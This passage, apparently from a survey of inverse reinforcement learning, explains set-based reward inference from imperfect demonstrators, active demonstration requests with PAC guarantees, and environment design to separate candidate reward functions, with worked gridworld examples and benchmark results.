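Another approach assumes only a limit on how much return a demonstrator's mistakes lose, without modeling the mistakes in detail. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the user sets this limit for each demonstrator. The observer then keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

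Imperfect demonstrators can still reveal a lot about the reward. Suppose one walker always takes the detour to avoid a single muddy cell, and the observer knows that this loses at most 0.05 compared with the best route. The penalty for mud must then be at least 0.098, because with a smaller penalty the detour would lose more than 0.05. A second walker always goes straight through three muddy cells and loses at most 0.14, so the penalty can't exceed 0.103. Together the two walkers show that the penalty is between 0.098 and 0.103, even though neither ever takes the best route.

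Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible reward functions, and shrinks it if the demonstrator spends enough time on unfamiliar actions and has a low enough declared limit on its loss. They also prove that the set can approach the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. This requires that, for each seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator rules it out and has a declared limit close to its actual loss. They construct cases in which maximum-entropy IRL and methods based on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error while the set-based method converges.

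To set the limits, someone has to judge how much each demonstrator is losing without knowing the reward function. If the user declared a limit of 0.03 for the first walker, the penalty would have to be at least 0.12, which contradicts the second walker's maximum of 0.103. The user can tell from the resulting empty set that something is wrong, but gets no such warning when the limits are too generous. Even with correct limits, the set still contains the reward function that is the same everywhere, so the user needs a further rule for choosing from it. Estimating the demonstrators' behaviour from limited data adds the sample requirements described earlier for feasible sets.

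### Choosing which demonstrations to request

Some of these ambiguities don't matter if the learner only needs a good policy, since shaping doesn't change which policy is best in the same environment. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues designed their method of requesting demonstrations to find such a policy. The learner stops requesting them when, with probability at least 1 − δ under its posterior, its policy's return is within ε of the best possible. Researchers call such a policy probably approximately correct (PAC).

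For each state, the learner tracks whether its chosen action is the best one, loses less than (1 − γ)ε, or loses more. It requests the demonstration that it expects to reveal most about these classifications. If the learner hasn't reached its target, there must be a state where a serious mistake has a probability of at least δ divided by the number of states. The demonstrator would act differently there depending on whether the learner was mistaken, so each request provides some minimum amount of information. The learner starts with finite uncertainty, so the expected number of requests is at most

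4h A²(A − 1)³S / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and h the initial uncertainty, which is at most ln 3 × S × A × (A − 1). For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, this gives about 1.5 trillion requests.

The experiments needed far fewer. On random ten-by-ten gridworlds with β = 4 and two possible starting cells, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached the PAC target with ε = δ = 0.1 by the 50th request. The unweighted version did about as well as an older method based on the risk of a poor policy. On eight-by-eight grids where the agent could start anywhere, the older method roughly matched the new ones. In the gridworld with the jail, the learner found an optimal policy within ten requests in all 16 runs.

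The guarantee assumes a known β and a finite number of states, although QVIRL's tests in Lunar Lander used similar requests with continuous states. The guarantee also applies only to the environment where the demonstrations took place. Even knowing the demonstrator's complete policy there would not remove the ambiguity from shaping.

### Designing environments that separate the candidates

If the learner can change the environment, it can seek the kind of evidence that Cao and colleagues' theorem requires. Swapping the buttons in A, for example, would immediately separate the original reward from the shaped one recorded by button. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose each new environment by solving

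max over environments T of min over policies π of E[V*(T) − V(T, π)]

The expectation is over the current posterior on reward functions. The program searches for an environment where no single policy comes close to the best possible performance under every plausible reward function. An impossible maze would not qualify, because every policy does equally badly there.

In their maze experiment, three goal cells each gave a reward of 1 and lava gave −1. The learner could move obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and saw two demonstrations in each maze. After seeing demonstrations in three mazes it had designed, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. With one fixed maze, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the others. Random mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, and some were impossible to solve.

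For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues used adversarial IRL, a relative of GAIL that learns a reward function. They replaced the posterior with separate reward estimates from each environment. Every method in the table used 50 demonstrations. The scores are for new environments, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 100.

| Training | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
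|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| One environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behavioural cloning | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer are simulated robots whose bodies and gravity varied between environments. Choosing the environments carefully helped in the maze and with Swimmer, but random variation was just as good for the other two robots. Behavioural cloning did best with Swimmer, where the same movements kept working after the changes.

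Environment design brings back much of the planning that other methods avoid. The number of policies the program must train grows with the square of the number of rounds. In every new environment, the demonstrator must also plan the way the observer assumes. Otherwise, a person who hesitates in an unfamiliar maze might appear to have different goals.
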